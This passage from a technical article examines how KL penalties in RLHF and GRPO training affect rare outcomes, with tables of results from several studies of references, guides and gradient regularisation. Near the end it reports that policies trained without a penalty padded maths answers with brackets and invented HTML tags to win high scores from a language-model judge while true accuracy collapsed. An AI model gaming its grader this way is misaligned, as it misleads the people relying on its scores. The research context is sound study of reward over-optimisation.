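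When Li and colleagues raised w from 0 to 0.8, the smaller model's MATH score rose from 51.0% to 60.0%, then slipped to 59.2% at w = 0.9. The TruthfulQA score was still 45.8% at w = 0.9, where the divergence near the reference is a hundred times weaker than ordinary KL. Perhaps a very weak penalty is enough to protect factual knowledge. Li and colleagues instead credit the one-sided cap, because the pull back toward the reference still grows without limit as a token's probability falls toward zero. Either explanation could be right, and neither the maths nor the factual scores measure whether a rare kind of solution came back.

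### Moving the reference

A developer can also keep β fixed and move the reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied reference resets, copying the current policy into the reference at fixed intervals, as in the hard version of TR-DPO. ProRL-1.5B-v2 also used reference resets.

If each round of training reaches its optimum, every round multiplies the odds by exp(ΔR/β) again. After i rounds, the odds of y* against a common outcome y are

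[π_ref(y*)/π_ref(y)]·exp(i·ΔR/β).

This is also the optimum for the original reference with a penalty of β/i. For the one-in-a-million outcome at β = 0.1, the first round brings the odds to 0.022 to 1 and the second brings them to 485 to 1. Resets can therefore make an outcome common when the penalty would otherwise keep it rare, but they don't change the odds between two outcomes with equal rewards, because the factor is then 1 in every round.

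Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of online posts. They used a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth, both to label the training preferences and to compare the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
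| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also tested whether a smaller β would work as well as the resets, as the formula suggests it should. With the smallest Pythia model, no fixed β matched the resets. The improvement therefore didn't come only from a weaker tie to the original model, so the resets' success is poor evidence that a fixed penalty had trapped good summaries.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain from resets to the reward model's accuracy. In each round, the reward rose quickly and levelled off. When training continued past that point, the policy moved to a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters made little difference to the reward, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's outputs. The next round then started from a policy whose outputs the reward model could score accurately. Resets also take many more gradient steps, which may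 account for part of the gain.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, move the reference continuously. They split the penalty between the initial model π₀ and the current policy π_t:

β·[a·KL(π_θ ‖ π₀) + (1 − a)·KL(π_θ ‖ π_t)].

Splitting the KL penalty between the initial model π₀ and the current policy π_t, with weights a and 1−a, has the same effect as a single penalty toward the blend π₀^a·π_t^(1−a), which follows the policy as it improves. He et al. argue that the blend lets the policy explore answers that the initial model rarely gives. Once the policy stops changing, however, the penalty toward the current policy is zero, which leaves an ordinary penalty toward the initial model with a smaller coefficient, a·β instead of β.

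In a helpfulness test, a judge model rated answers from PPO with the split penalty above those from ordinary PPO 58.5% of the time. The split version also earned more reward at the same KL divergence from the initial model, so a smaller effective β can't be the whole explanation. Like the summarisation results, these are average scores, so a general improvement in common answers could produce them.

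### Reshaping the reference

Lee and colleagues keep the penalty but change what it ties the policy to. Their method, SAGE, multiplies the reference by a guide function q, which makes the optimal policy proportional to

q·π_ref·exp(R/β).

At β = 0.1, the guide would have to favour the one-in-a-million outcome y* by a factor of more than 45 to put it ahead of the common outcome. Using the guide is mathematically equivalent to adding a bonus of β·log q to the reward, so SAGE is related to MARA.

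The training program can't know in advance which rare answers are good, so Lee and colleagues base the guide on uncertainty. In their most successful version, each token contributes a factor of

1 + γ·max(0, H − τ),

where H is the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities at that point, τ is a threshold and γ sets the strength. An answer that passes through ten extra uncertain points, with a factor of 1.5 at each, gains a factor of 58 overall.

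This can help a rare answer only indirectly. H measures how uncertain the policy is before it chooses a word, so every word it could choose gets the same factor. If a sentence about the jumper could continue with either "vinegar" or "hot water", the guide gives vinegar no advantage at that point. Vinegar gains only if the text after it has more points where the policy is uncertain than the text after "hot water", and a muddled answer could gain in the same way.

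The average results on the three sets of maths problems were:

| Training method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without KL | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO with SAGE | 28.4% | 72.9% |

SAGE did best on both measures, but its lead over ordinary GRPO appears to be only one to two standard errors, judging by the spread between seeds.

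Lee and colleagues also made the most direct measurement of a rare outcome's return. They took correct solutions to problems from AIME, an American maths competition, and counted how many used proof by contradiction. The share was 0.7% for the starting model, 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% after GRPO with SAGE. The GRPO figure is what the equal-reward formula predicts. (The formula doesn't explain everything, because GRPO raised the share of solutions that set up explicit constraints from 46% to 60%.)

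The fourfold rise is encouraging, but the count came from a keyword search, which can't distinguish a proof by contradiction from a solution that merely uses the phrase. Lee and colleagues also didn't report the count for GRPO without a penalty, so we can't tell whether the guide was necessary or any loosening would have worked. The outcome also wasn't extremely rare. At 0.7%, it would appear in about one group in twenty if each group had eight correct solutions.

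### Outcomes that the penalty fails to preserve

Other researchers report the opposite problem, that the KL penalty doesn't stop a policy from abandoning solutions the reference already gives. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME problems peaked. They then continued training from that checkpoint, also using it as the reference, and tried several values of β.

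With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the fall in test scores. At β = 1, the scores neither fell nor improved. Results were similar with two estimators of the KL penalty, one of which gives unbiased gradients, so the estimator used in GRPO is unlikely to be the cause.

The divergence measurements suggest that the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL is the cause. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, so the policy was still dropping solutions. Dropping an answer adds especially little to the reverse KL when the reference rarely gives that answer. With the original stain-removal reference, a policy that never recommended vinegar but kept the other two answers in proportion would have a reverse KL of just 0.01.

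Huang and colleagues also tried using the original base model as the reference in the second phase, and performance fell quickly. They give no figures, but the result fits Cha and Cho's limit argument better than most experiments do, because the policy didn't start this phase at the reference.

Their remedy, ARMOR, puts one correct answer from the reference into every group of responses, so the policy keeps training on solutions it might otherwise stop producing. It also calculates each update for a mixture of the policy and the reference, which allows larger changes to tokens to which the reference gives high probability. Compared with the best DAPO checkpoint, ARMOR raised average accuracy on three maths benchmarks from 40.6% to 45.8%, and pass@16 from 60.5% to 62.3%. Adding the reference's answers was enough to stabilise training, but training with the mixture alone eventually collapsed.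 ARMOR protects what the reference can already do, but it can't supply the vinegar answer if the reference never produces it.

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) define a strategy as a group of responses whose probabilities rise or fall together when training updates the model. They treat each strategy as a single outcome with one reward, and prove that a KL penalty can't stop the model from concentrating almost entirely on the best strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β.

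The proof is less general than it sounds, because its result depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose two strategies are equally common in the reference, and one gives the right answer 90% of the time and the other 80%. If each strategy counts as a single outcome, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, then at β = 0.01 the better one becomes 22,000 times as likely as the other. The exact optimum over individual responses instead favours the correct answers within each strategy, which gives the two strategies probabilities of 53% and 47%. A real network falls somewhere between these cases, because its shared parameters make it hard to raise the probability of only the correct answers.

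In Huang, Xu and Li's experiments, the KL penalty made little difference to the best scores. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 43.3% on the 2026 AIME problems with GRPO, with or without the penalty, and both kinds of run collapsed late in training. The researchers' own method, Mesh Learning, scored 56.7%, which is 16 more correct answers out of 120 (four attempts at each of 30 problems). It gives the model four different suggested solution methods for each training problem and adds a term that holds back whichever method is growing fastest, using the reference only to measure that growth. On these AIME problems, the suggestions gave no gain over GRPO without the added term.

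### Good and bad rare outcomes

All of these changes have the same weakness: the KL penalty depends only on probabilities under the policy and the reference, so only the reward can distinguish a good rare answer from a bad one.

Suppose the reference gives one in a million to a good answer and one in a million to a string of nonsense. The reward model gives the common answer 0 and the good answer 1, both correctly, but mistakenly gives the nonsense 1.2. The optimal policies are:

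| β | Common answer | Good rare answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 1.9% | 14% |
| 0.08 | 22% | 5.9% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 0.004% | 1.8% | 98% |

Loosening the penalty makes the good answer slightly more common at first, but loosening it further replaces it with nonsense. No value of β makes the good answer the most common. With an accurate reward, β = 0.05 would have given it a probability above 99%.

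This is reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 using a gold reward model as the measure of true quality, and Ackermann and colleagues borrowed this design for their summarisation experiments. They also compared an accurate reward with a flawed one by training Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school maths problems, with either a program or a small language model checking the answers. The language model was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, but the policy could still get high scores for wrong answers. The table gives true accuracy after training.

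| Who checked the answers | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, removing the penalty improved the smaller model and barely affected the larger one. When a language model checked them, removing the penalty did harm, and the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9%, from 37.5% before training. Policies trained without a penalty had learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which earned high scores from the judge. The original model would seldom have written such text, so here the penalty suppressed a rare outcome that should stay rare. The larger models had only one run each,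 but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation (the last column) as an alternative to the penalty. It subtracts γ·‖∇J‖² from the average reward J, where ∇J is the gradient of J and γ sets the strength. A large gradient means that a small change in the policy would change the reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that errors in a reward often form narrow, steep peaks, where a few odd symbols turn a low score into a high one. Their method steers training away from these peaks without tying the policy to a reference.

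Ackermann and colleagues' method beat the KL penalty in all four settings, so a developer who drops the penalty can still guard against a flawed reward. But the argument for the method depends on the assumption that similar answers deserve similar rewards. In maths, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, and a rare good answer could also deserve a much higher reward than the answers most similar to it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that a reward can be wrong across a broad region where it barely changes, in which case their method might make things worse.

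Another approach is to estimate where the reward is uncertain. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) consider two answers with almost equal estimated rewards, where the slightly better estimate is much less certain. RLHF and DPO would favour the uncertain answer, although the other is safer. Barla and colleagues instead train several policies on separate parts of the preference data and give each answer the lowest score it gets from any of them. A nonsensical string that only one policy scores highly then gets a low score. A rare good answer can score well only if it appears in enough of the data for all the policies to score it highly.

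Loosening the KL penalty helps to the extent that the reward is accurate for answers the reference model rarely gives. This accuracy is hard to achieve if the preference pairs come from the reference model, because the reward model has had the least training on those answers. A program that checks the final answer to a maths problem can often score it correctly even if the method is new. But a reward model that was never trained on a comparison between recommending vinegar and recommending a hot wash has to extrapolate, and a smaller β gives the extrapolated scores more influence.
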